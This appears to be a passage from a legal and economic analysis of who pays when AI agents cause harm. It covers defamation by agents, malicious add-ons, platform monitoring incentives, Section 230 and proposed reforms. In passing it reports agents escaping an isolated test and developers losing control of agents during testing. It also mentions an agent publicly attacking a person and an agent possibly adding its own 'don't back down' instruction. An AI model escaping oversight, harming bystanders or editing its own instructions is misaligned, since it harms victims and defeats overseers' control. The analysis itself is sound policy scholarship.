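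Product liability would fit the incident less well, because a model still in testing may not be on the market. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agent escaped from what was supposed to be an isolated test, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released".

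California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two legal theories that don't require it to show how much any particular victim lost. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by deceiving the public about its safety and by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The second is that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

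OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. That other labs face the same challenge is not much of a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none. And if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to say that it couldn't have foreseen it. The later safeguards are more relevant to whether a judge still needs to order changes than to whether OpenAI is liable.

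The nuisance theory is uncertain. A California appeals court used it in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. California also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would matter far more than a penalty of that size. The state also seeks an order restoring money that people and organisations lost.

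### When several agents cause one loss

To prove causation, a victim normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. This isn't difficult when the chain of events is simple, even if it involves many agents. In Case B, every step from writing the add-on to installing it was necessary for the harm, so the dispute will mostly be about who was at fault.

The but-for test works badly when more agents contribute to a harm than were needed to cause it. Suppose Moltbook features an add-on once 100 agents recommend it, and 150 agents with 150 different deployers do so. Every deployer can truthfully say that the add-on would have been featured without its agent, so if courts applied the test strictly, none of the 150 would count as a cause.

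The American Law Institute's 2010 restatement of tort law addresses this problem with the example of three people who independently lean on a car and push it off a cliff, when any two would have been enough. All three are causes, because each was part of a group whose combined force was sufficient to move the car. The restatement makes an exception for trivial contributions, and one recommendation out of 150 might be trivial. The deployers may also not have been careless. The owner would do better to sue Moltbook over its rule for featuring add-ons, because the add-on wouldn't have been featured without that rule. However, Section 230 would probably protect the rule as a neutral tool.

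Sometimes the victim can't tell which agent or add-on did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The companion couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. An owner whose agent installed two destructive add-ons on the same evening could use this rule, but only if both authors were at fault. Both hunters were also in court, whereas the author of an add-on may be impossible to find.

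Missing logs make this situation more likely. An add-on that wipes an owner's disk may also wipe the agent's log, and the other relevant logs belong to strangers. In the United States, the owner can ask the court to order those strangers to produce them. The EU directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case. Its presumption for products without logs applies only where the law required logging, and the law doesn't require it for most personal agents. The rule on excessive difficulty would probably help the owner more.

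### Case B: who pays for the destroyed files

Suppose an owner in Case B loses files worth $100,000. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the add-on's author, 25% to the agent's developer and 15% to the registry operator. Nobody can find the author.

Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $100,000 from either the developer or the registry. The one that pays can then ask the other for a contribution. If they divide the author's share in proportion to their own fault, the developer ends up paying 25/40 of the loss and the registry 15/40. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, and the owner bears the author's share.

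| Rule | Owner receives | Developer pays | Registry pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $100,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| Proportionate | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Joint and several, registry exempt | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate, registry exempt | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

In the last two rows, Section 230 protects the registry, but the jury would still have assigned it 15% of the fault. The exemption costs the developer $37,500 under joint liability and the owner $15,000 under proportionate liability.

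The owner may also be partly at fault, for example for giving the agent access to everything and keeping no backup. If the jury put 20% of the fault on the owner and reduced the other shares to match, the owner would receive $80,000 under joint liability or $32,000 under proportionate liability, as long as the registry isn't exempt.

States differ on which rule applies. California uses joint liability for financial losses, such as the value of the files, and proportionate liability for distress. Arizona uses proportionate liability for most claims and lets juries assign fault to people who aren't in court. Florida has also largely abolished joint liability, but its Supreme Court made an exception in 1997, when it refused to let Walmart reduce its share by blaming an unknown gunman who had shot a woman in the store's car park. The same reasoning would stop a careless registry or developer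 from shifting 60% of the loss to an author who deliberately destroyed the files.

In the EU, everyone liable under the directive is jointly liable. If a commercial developer sold an unsafe agent, the developer would owe the owner the whole loss and couldn't deduct the author's share. But if files worth $90,000 were for the owner's business, the directive would cover only the remaining $10,000.

The other possible defendants would probably pay nothing. The deployer whose agent shared the link may not have known what the add-on did, and Section 230 protects users who pass on other people's information. It also protects the network that carried the link, unless the network told agents to install such add-ons. An American owner's best option is therefore to sue the company that sold the agent. If the agent was a free program from volunteers, and the registry had no warning about the add-on,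 the owner will most likely bear the whole $100,000 loss.

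## How liability rules change what operators spend on oversight

A platform operator that wants to make money supervises agents up to the point where more supervision would cost more than it saves. The costs include scanners, staff, and customers who leave because the operator blocked their agents. The savings are mostly damages the operator doesn't have to pay, so changing the liability rules can change how much it supervises.

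Operators have some reason to supervise even without liability. A registry that keeps supplying destructive add-ons, as in Case B, will lose users. But Moltbook doesn't lose a user when one of its agents accuses the schoolteacher in Case A, because she never used the site. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call people like her "involuntary bystanders" and argue that the case for platform liability is strongest when bystanders are the victims.

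### Judgment-proof deployers and gatekeepers

Making only the deployer pay would in principle be cheapest, since the deployer can often prevent the harm at little cost, but this fails when the deployer can't pay for all the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss. That person treats the loss as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They will therefore take too little care, and may take up a risky activity they would avoid if they had to pay the full $100,000.

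Insurance doesn't necessarily solve this. If the same person bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear themselves, so they might reasonably refuse to buy it. Shavell also shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful person owes nothing under negligence. That makes taking care worthwhile even for someone with fairly little to lose.

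Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but could have prevented. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to the internet:

- practicable penalties can't deter serious misconduct
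- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers have alternatives
- legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost

Anonymous deployers are hard to deter, and operators have little reason to protect outsiders. It is less clear that operators can reliably prevent harm, because a deployer whose agent is banned from one network can move it to another. An agent can also publish on its own blog, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh did.

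The cost of oversight depends on what the gatekeeper has to find out. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them. A registry acts as a bouncer when it rejects add-ons containing a command to wipe a disk. Preventing defamation requires a chaperone, and Zittrain doubts that online services can easily judge whether the material they carry is true. Moltbook has some of a chaperone's influence because it can rewrite its agents' instructions, but that doesn't help it check whether a claim that a teacher stole money is true.

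### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In one month, 100,000 agents on a network cause 100 harms of $5,000 each. Basic monitoring costs the operator $100,000 and halves the harm. Intensive monitoring costs $250,000 and prevents 90% of the harm, but also blocks useful agents worth $100,000 to their users.

The last four rows of the table show what the operator pays for monitoring and damages under each rule. They apply if the deployers can't pay, lawsuits cost nothing, every victim with a valid claim sues, and the operator loses no revenue by blocking a useful agent.

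| | No monitoring | Basic | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Remaining harm | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss to users of blocked agents | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Total cost to society** | **$500,000** | **$350,000** | **$400,000** |
| Operator pays under immunity | $0 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Operator pays under liability after notice | $100,000 | $150,000 | $260,000 |
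| Operator pays under negligence | $500,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Operator pays under strict liability | $500,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 |

Basic monitoring is best for society. Intensive monitoring would prevent another $200,000 of harm, but it would cost an extra $250,000, of which the operator would bear $150,000 and users $100,000.

Under immunity, the operator doesn't monitor, because it would spend money and save nothing.

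Under liability after notice, the operator pays only for harm it was told about and failed to stop. If that is a fifth of the harm, it owes $100,000 without monitoring. Basic monitoring would reduce this to $50,000 but cost $100,000, so the operator still doesn't monitor. It would start monitoring only if notices covered more than 40% of the harm. An operator that acted promptly on notices would owe even less and have even less reason to look for harm itself.

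Suppose courts applying a negligence rule treat basic monitoring as reasonable care. The operator then chooses basic monitoring, because it costs $100,000 and ends its liability. Without monitoring, the operator could owe $500,000. Even if a court awarded only the $250,000 in harm that basic monitoring would have prevented, the operator would owe more than the monitoring costs.

Under strict liability, the operator pays for all remaining harm and chooses intensive monitoring. This saves it $50,000 compared with basic monitoring but leaves society $50,000 worse off, because the operator ignores the $100,000 its users lose. One remedy is to award less than the full harm. If damages were between $2,000 and $3,750 for each $5,000 harm, the operator would choose basic monitoring. Spier and Van Loo similarly propose reducing damages by the benefits other people get from the activity.

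The result for strict liability depends heavily on the assumption that every victim sues. If only a fifth of them did, the operator would pay the same amounts as in the row for liability after notice, and it wouldn't monitor at all. Few people would go to court over $5,000. Spier and Van Loo report estimates that injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay in tort cases, and that much of the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. For harms that rarely lead to lawsuits, they suggest punitive damages, class actions or, ideally, enforcement by a public agency.

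The operator may be judgment-proof too. A start-up worth less than $300,000 would go bankrupt under strict liability whatever it did, so it would have no financial reason to monitor. Under negligence, it could survive by spending $100,000 on basic monitoring. This argument applies Shavell's point about negligence to the platform instead of the deployer.

If better software reduces the cost of intensive monitoring from $250,000 to $150,000, its total cost to society falls to $300,000, which makes it the best choice. An operator under strict liability chooses it without waiting for a court ruling. Under negligence, the operator stays with basic monitoring until a court decides that reasonable care now requires more. Negligence therefore works well only if courts keep up with the technology, which is difficult when moderation software improves every few months and a lawsuit takes years.

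### A formal model of platform liability

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models similar choices mathematically. Firms pay a platform each time they interact with its users, who join for free. On an agent network, the firms would be deployers. Some deployers are harmful and others are safe, and the harmful ones gain more from each interaction. The platform can't tell them apart without an audit, but it can raise its price or pay for audits that catch some of the harmful ones. In the basic version of the model, audits never block safe deployers, lawsuits are free, and users can't refuse a particular interaction.

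Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harmful deployer gains $15 from an interaction and has a 20% chance of causing a $100 loss. A safe deployer gains $10 and has a 2% chance of causing the same loss. An interaction with a harmful deployer therefore costs society $5 on average, the $20 of expected harm minus the $15 gain.

If deployers can't pay any damages, the platform charges $10, the most that safe deployers will pay. It can't use a higher price to drive out the harmful ones, because the safe ones would leave first. Without liability, the platform earns $10 from every harmful interaction and doesn't audit. If it has to pay the full $100 whenever harm occurs, it loses $10 on average on each harmful interaction. Society loses only $5, so the platform spends too much on audits. The best amount of liability is $75, which makes the platform's average loss equal to society's.

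In general, the best amount of platform liability is H − D − (1 − s/h)(T − D), where H is the harm, D is what the deployer can pay, and s and h are the chances that a safe and a harmful deployer cause the harm. T is the difference between the two deployers' gains divided by the difference between those chances, or about $28 here. The formula applies when D is no more than T. If deployers can pay more than T, harmful ones become less willing to join than safe ones, and the platform can drive them out by raising its price. If deployers can pay for all the harm they cause, the platform doesn't need to be liable.

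The main result is that platforms should pay when deployers can't, but often less than the full harm. The reason for charging them less is debatable because it counts the harmful deployer's profit as a benefit to society. That may be fair for a hobbyist whose useful agent sometimes makes mistakes, but it is odd for a scammer. If the scammer's profit didn't count, the platform would pay the full $100.

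In Hua and Spier's model, if audits sometimes block safe deployers, the best amount of liability stays the same or rises, because the platform loses their fees and becomes reluctant to audit. By contrast, the operator in the earlier example lost nothing by blocking useful agents, so strict liability made it block too many. A network that admits agents for free is therefore more likely to block too many useful agents than one that charges them.

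Hua and Spier also consider online shops, where users can refuse to buy. If buyers bear all the harm themselves and can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers, platform liability is unnecessary because buyers will pay more on a safer site. But if they can't see this, liability helps even when they understand the risks. The owners in Case B are in a similar position, since they can't easily tell how well a registry scans its add-ons.

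*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model, which Grimmelmann developed with the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which an operator knows only how likely each post is to be harmful. The operator can remove the post, leave it up, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. Suppose a post earns the operator 10 cents and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. Under strict liability, the operator expects to pay 50 cents in damages if it leaves the post up. If checking the post costs a dollar, the operator will remove it without checking, even if it is worth two dollars to readers.

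### When looking for harm creates liability

An operator that is liable only for harm it knows about may choose not to monitor its platform. The *Prodigy* ruling created a similar incentive, as the court acknowledged. Hua and Spier cite research arguing that the EU's exemption also creates "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity".

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Under liability after notice, basic monitoring costs the operator $150,000 in total, including $50,000 in damages. Suppose the monitoring software also warns of half the remaining harm, but the operator doesn't act on the warnings because most such warnings are false alarms. If victims can use them to prove knowledge, the damages rise to $125,000 and the total to $225,000, while doing nothing would still cost $100,000.

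An AI moderator may make this problem worse. A human moderator who glances at a post leaves little evidence, but software can record a dated warning, with reasons, for every item it checks. A victim's lawyer could ask for those records.

In the United States, Section 230 largely removes the risk that monitoring outside agents' posts will make an operator liable, because the operator stays protected even after it learns of a harmful post. This also removes much of the legal pressure to act on what it finds. Monitoring can still create liability for claims that Section 230 doesn't cover, such as copyright. In a 2012 copyright case against YouTube, a federal appeals court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that does little about an operator that never looked and so suspects nothing in particular.

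Negligence rules give operators less reason to avoid learning about harm, because failing to look for it can itself be negligent. Spier and Van Loo argue that courts should consider what a platform could have prevented, not how much it had chosen to screen in the past. Under that test, an operator would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

Article 7 of the EU's DSA doesn't protect an operator that finds illegal content and leaves it up, so an operator can still reduce its risk by not looking, at least if it is too small to have risk-assessment duties. Buiten (2021), in *The Digital Services Act*, questions whether a liability exemption based on a passive, neutral role suits platforms that moderate as much as today's do. The *Russmedia* duty to check for sensitive personal data reduces what an operator gains by not looking.

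An operator can also set its moderation agent to hide everything it flags. The operator would then never ignore a warning, but the agent would hide many harmless posts too.

### Mistaken copyright removals

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a US host from copyright claims if it doesn't know about an infringement and promptly removes the material after a notice. The host has little to gain from defending a user's upload, and rights holders now send notices in bulk. YouTube processed more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, and software handled over 99% of them, according to Spier and Van Loo.

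Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had collected over six months. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. The study didn't measure how often material was wrongly removed, and its figures may not apply to other hosts because nearly all the requests went to Google's web search.

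YouTube's own figures suggest a much lower error rate for its matching software. In the first half of 2021, the software generated about 722 million claims, and uploaders successfully disputed around 2.2 million, or 0.3%. The true error rate is probably higher, because many people don't bother to dispute a claim or are afraid to. Many of these claims let the rights holder collect advertising revenue while the video stayed up, so a mistaken claim didn't always take the video down.

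This experience should apply fairly well to copies of a known malicious add-on, because software can compare a new file with one that experts have already examined. It applies poorly to the teacher's case, because no reference file shows which accusations are false. Agents could also send millions of complaints or automatically dispute every removal, which would make both complaints and disputes less informative. But the operator of an agent network can often hold a doubtful post for checking instead of deleting it.

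### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

Congress passed FOSTA in March 2018, and the president signed it in April. The law made an exception to Section 230, which *You Can't Say That on the Internet* (2021) describes as imposing some liability on sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its US personal ads within days of the vote, though most of them had nothing to do with trafficking. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services.

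The US Government Accountability Office (2021), in *Sex Trafficking*, reviewed federal cases and found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once by March 2021. It also reported that the market had split up and some sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to gather.

In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed sex workers about FOSTA's effects. Of 98 people who answered online, about 72% reported greater financial instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the government had seized Backpage, the largest site for sex work advertisements, just before FOSTA became law. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage FOSTA caused. Craigslist's decision is clearer evidence, because the company gave the law as its reason.

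A platform for which agents are a minor part of the business might react as Craigslist did and ban them entirely. Moltbook couldn't do that without closing, so it would probably restrict what agents may discuss, especially if the new liability was large or vague. Software supervision might make such extreme reactions less common because it costs operators less than closing a service, but only if the law specifies how much supervision is enough.

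American manufacturers' spending on research rose with liability at low and moderate levels and fell when liability was high, according to research by Viscusi and Moore that Spier and Van Loo discuss. Manufacturers can often make a product safer by redesigning it, and an agent network can do the same by changing its instructions or limits. But a manufacturer has much more control over its own product than a network has over agents that other people run.

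### Germany's network law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, passed in 2017, threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they handled complaints badly. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* describes a duty to remove hate speech and other material within 24 hours of a complaint, but that deadline applied only to manifestly unlawful posts. Networks usually had a week to remove other unlawful posts.

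The law seems to have reduced some harm. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared German towns with more and fewer far-right social media users before and after the law took effect. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of how much towns differ) of far-right social media use. Comparing towns avoids attributing every national change to the law, but other events could still have affected those towns differently.

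*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) examined a possible drawback of liability rules, the removal of lawful speech. It collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess whether those were lawful. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful. These figures don't show that the German law caused the deletions, because platforms also remove lawful insults and spam under their own rules, and commenters or page administrators may have deleted some comments themselves. The shares were also high in Sweden and France, which had no equivalent law.

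The German results may not apply to agents, because people can learn from a deletion and stop posting abuse. An agent may reword the same accusation and post it again, and its deployer may never notice the deletion. A 24-hour deadline is also long for a network whose agents check the feed every half hour, since thousands of them could repeat the accusation or install the add-on before the deadline.

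## Proposed reforms and what each would make operators do

Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways to change who pays when an AI agent does harm. None of the bills seems to have become law by 6 December 2026, and some of the ideas have no draft text. Most of the bills concern AI companies in general, so their effect on a platform used by other people's agents often depends on wording written with chatbots in mind.

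### Removing Section 230 for AI output, or repealing it

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have ended Section 230 protection for claims involving a service's own use or provision of generative AI. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the lawyer Collin Walke, who expected courts to extend the statute as far as possible and saw the bill as an attempt to prevent this. The bill failed in the Senate after Ted Cruz objected.

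The bill would have changed little for the schoolteacher in Case A. If Grok invents the accusation, X probably has no Section 230 defence anyway, though the bill would have spared her from having to argue the point. If an outside agent posts the accusation on Moltbook, the deployer is the one using generative AI, so Moltbook would keep its protection.

However, the word "use" could have discouraged services from moderating with generative AI. If Moltbook's AI moderator read the accusation and let it through, the teacher could argue that her claim involves Moltbook's use of generative AI. Moltbook could avoid that argument in future by moderating with a cruder filter, or not at all. Congress could solve this by limiting the exception to content that the service's own AI created.

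Hawley now wants to repeal Section 230 completely. He is one of ten senators behind the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced on 17 December 2025. It would repeal the statute two years after enactment. Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would instead repeal it on 31 December 2026, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*. Neither bill seems to have left committee. Durbin repeated his call for repeal in March, after juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable (MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026)).

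After a repeal, state defamation law would decide the teacher's claim against Moltbook. Courts would probably treat a host like a bookshop, which is liable if it knows or should know about a libel, so her complaint would be evidence that Moltbook knew. Moltbook still wouldn't be strictly liable, because *Gertz* requires some fault. In Case B, the registry would have to defend against negligence claims over the destructive add-on, so it would have a good reason to scan what it stores.

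Repealing Section 230 would make operators respond to complaints, but it might not make them look for false accusations. Looking could increase their risk of liability, especially if a court revived the *Prodigy* ruling.

Small operators have the best argument against repeal. They could go bankrupt defending cases they would eventually win, and might delete anything that attracts a complaint, or ban agents, much as Craigslist closed its personal ads. In *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, 2025), Hageman presents the expiry date as a way to force Congress to write something better. But the bills contain no fallback, so if Congress failed to agree on a replacement, nobody could be sure which of the two rulings from the 1990s would apply to agents.

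### Treating AI systems as products

Durbin and Hawley also introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty. It would also be strictly liable if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people using it in foreseeable ways. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists no step after the bill's introduction. In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Rachel Ventura proposed similar rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026).

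The federal bill covers financial and reputational injury, which the EU's directive does not, so the teacher could use it. Also unlike the directive, it has no exemption for free software. It defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own use or someone else's, which would include the volunteers behind OpenClaw.

If Grok accused the teacher, she could sue xAI as the developer and X as the deployer, because the bill uses "deployer" for anyone who operates an AI system for other people. But if X asked, the court would have to dismiss it from the case, as long as xAI was in the case and able to pay, and X had neither substantially modified Grok nor deliberately misused it. The teacher would still have to prove fault, because *Gertz* requires it and Congress can't remove that requirement with a product liability statute.

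The person who set an outside agent to work would pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise that person would be liable only for deliberate misuse or for a "substantial modification", a deliberate change that the developer didn't authorise or reasonably anticipate and that alters the product's purpose or use. Telling an OpenClaw agent not to back down, as in MJ Rathbun's personality file, probably wouldn't qualify, because OpenClaw's developer expects users to write such files. If the agent added the line itself, no person made a deliberate change.

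Under the bill, Moltbook would be neither the developer nor the deployer of an outside agent, unless a court decided that sending the agent instructions every half hour amounts to operating it. The bill doesn't mention Section 230, so Moltbook could presumably still rely on it.

The owners in Case B would gain more. They could sue the developer of the agent that installed the add-on, and point to a safer design in which the agent asks first. The bill doesn't make clear whether they would need to show a safer design for a strict liability claim, because its section on alternative designs refers back to the clause on carelessness. The developer couldn't rely on a licence that unreasonably limited its liability. A foreign developer would have to name a representative living in the United States before offering its product there. This would make the developer easier to sue, but might not make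 it easier to collect damages.

The bill would mostly lead developers to add safeguards, but would give platforms that only host agents little new reason to supervise them. This makes sense in Case B because a confirmation step in the agent works no matter which registry the add-on comes from.

The treatment of volunteers is harder to defend. Strict liability could lead them to stop publishing useful software, while victims would recover little from people with no money. Deployers could pay instead, but many of them are hobbyists too. Exempting non-commercial software, as the EU does, would be better, provided that companies selling products built on it remained liable. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, a problem the National Law Review points out. Congress could remove that clause without weakening the rest of the bill.

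### Extending the EU exemption in return for risk duties

Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo's proposal on Verfassungsblog would reduce liability for AI-generated text. Under their "stick-and-carrot" approach, operators would have to meet DSA duties such as assessing systemic risks, publishing information about the service, and giving priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations approved by regulators. In return, the hosting exemption would cover what a model writes in response to a user's prompt. Bassini and Palumbo want to avoid strict liability for content from a "black box", partly because they think it would make European companies less competitive.

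Proponents of changing the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) haven't drafted an amendment. The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of simplification proposals from November 2025, would not change the exemption. The DSA requires the Commission to evaluate the whole regulation by November 2027, which would be a natural time to consider the idea.

If Grok accused the teacher under this regime, X would owe her nothing for the period before she complained. She would be worse off than under the Hamburg and Munich decisions, which treat such statements as the company's own. Her position against Moltbook over an outside agent's post would not change.

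The operator of a chatbot would have to build a complaints system and then stop the model from repeating the accusation. Stopping it is harder than deleting a post, because the model can produce the same claim in new words. One crude solution is to block the person's name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT cut off answers containing the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. If a teacher had a common name, blocking it might also block answers about other people with that name.

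The main objection is that the hosting exemption makes sense when the victim can sue whoever supplied the content, but when a model invents an accusation, there is no other supplier to sue. Bassini and Palumbo could reply that risk management protects everyone, including the many victims who would never sue. That is a fair exchange for exempting a service as large as ChatGPT, but a poor one for smaller companies, which they think would particularly benefit, because Articles 34 and 35 impose risk duties only on the largest services. Smaller companies would get most of the exemption's protection with few of the duties unless the new rules extended some of those duties to them and made the exemption depend on meeting them.

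### Duties for whoever coordinates the agents

When several agents work together, a coordinating program often divides the job, assigns the parts to specialised agents and checks the results. Hacker and Holweg (2026) call this the "orchestration layer" in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. They argue that oversight needs to shift towards it because one coordinating agent can spread a mistake to many others.

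They consider adding a category of "GPAI agents" (for general-purpose AI) to the EU's AI Act, with duties for the companies that assemble them. This would address a shared risk once, at its source, as the act already does for models. It would also close some gaps: a powerful agent can run on a model too small to trigger the act's systemic-risk duties, and an agent that installs security updates on people's laptops isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses. Against the new category, they argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, that another layer of rules would burden small companies, and that cybersecurity and liability laws already cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, which is more cautious than their call for a shift in oversight suggests.

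*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren, gives a reason to doubt that one coordinator should carry the whole burden. The risks appear when agents interact, but the causes are spread across the companies that train the models and design and configure the systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents increase the differences in what these companies know. But a coordinator can at least see the interactions, which a model developer often can't.

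It isn't clear that Moltbook is a coordinator in this sense. It assigns no jobs and collects no results, but it tells agents when to visit and what to check. If the duty covered such instructions, Moltbook might have to test each change to its instruction file before sending it out. It could avoid the duty by removing the file, but then it would lose its quickest way to correct every agent at once. A duty that depended on the number of agents on a network would avoid this problem.

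Such a duty wouldn't directly make anyone pay the teacher or the owners in Case B. It could still help them in court, because breaking a safety rule is often evidence of carelessness, and in the EU it can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

Hacker and Holweg prefer narrower changes to the AI Act. Companies that use autonomous agents for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, would have to review them at set intervals, and model developers would have to share the information those companies need to comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start by listing every external action an agent can take. It concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. The high-risk rules wouldn't normally apply to a hobbyist's agent on Moltbook, but a list of actions would help in Case B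 by showing the developer and the owner that the agent could install strangers' code.

Their contract proposals would matter more in Case C. Under a "traffic light" system, customers would choose a standard level of authority for their agents, and each agent would carry a certificate that a shop's software could read. Suppose the certificate allows purchases up to €500 and the agent orders twelve coffee machines for €3,000. The customer wouldn't have to pay, because the shop could have seen the limit. If the only limit were a private instruction to the agent to buy one machine, the order would still be binding. Shops would therefore have a reason to check certificates before shipping, and checking would cost almost nothing once the certificates were standard. Hacker and Holweg would also ban agents from making some deals, such as commitments above a set value, which they suggest might be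 €1 million.

### Identifying agents and their deployers

Srinivasan (2026) proposes giving agents standard identities and requiring a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The log would cover less than a record of everything an agent does, which Hacker and Holweg warn would take an enormous amount of storage and energy.

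Identification rules would work better if operators got something in return, such as an exemption from liability for posts by deployers they can identify. No current bill seems to include this for agent platforms, but English defamation law has a similar rule. Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, a website operator has a defence if it didn't post the statement itself. It can lose the defence if the victim can't identify the author and the operator doesn't follow a set procedure after a complaint. The operator has 48 hours to contact the author, who then has five days to respond. If the author doesn't reply, the operator must remove the post to keep its defence. An author who wants the post to stay up must give the operator a name and postal address, though the victim may need a court order to get those details.

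An agent could give a false name by email, so an agent platform would have to verify deployers' identities when they register. Moltbook, for example, would then spend money on identity checks and logs but would have little reason to read what agents post. A teacher harmed by a student's agent would learn whom to sue, but would recover nothing if the student had no savings.

An identity check could have a greater effect in Case B. A few accounts published most of the malicious add-ons on ClawHub, and the check would make it harder to replace a banned account. Professional criminals could still buy stolen documents to pass it.

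Some governments already have parts of such a system. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises organisations to limit what agents can access, make them identifiable and keep people accountable for them. Following it doesn't exempt an operator from liability. China has long required online services to verify users' real identities, and since September 2025 it has required platforms to check AI-generated content for labels and mark it. Together, these identity and labelling rules would make an agent's owner much easier to find, though the labelling rules weren't written specifically for agents.

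China's example also illustrates the strongest objection, since a system that lets victims find deployers also lets governments find critics. Limiting identification to people who run agents would help, because they could still post anonymously themselves. So would having a separate firm hold the names until a court asks for them. A badly designed exemption could also protect an operator that knowingly leaves up a destructive add-on, as long as it has a copy of the author's passport. The exemption should therefore end when the operator learns of clear illegality.

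### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Even a deployer with a verified name may be unable to pay, and compulsory insurance addresses that problem most directly. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It defined operators as those who control an AI system's risks, which includes many deployers but not platforms as such. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some serious financial losses. The Commission's 2022 proposal left out both strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the Commission later withdrew it. The AI LEAD Act includes strict liability for developers but doesn't require insurance.

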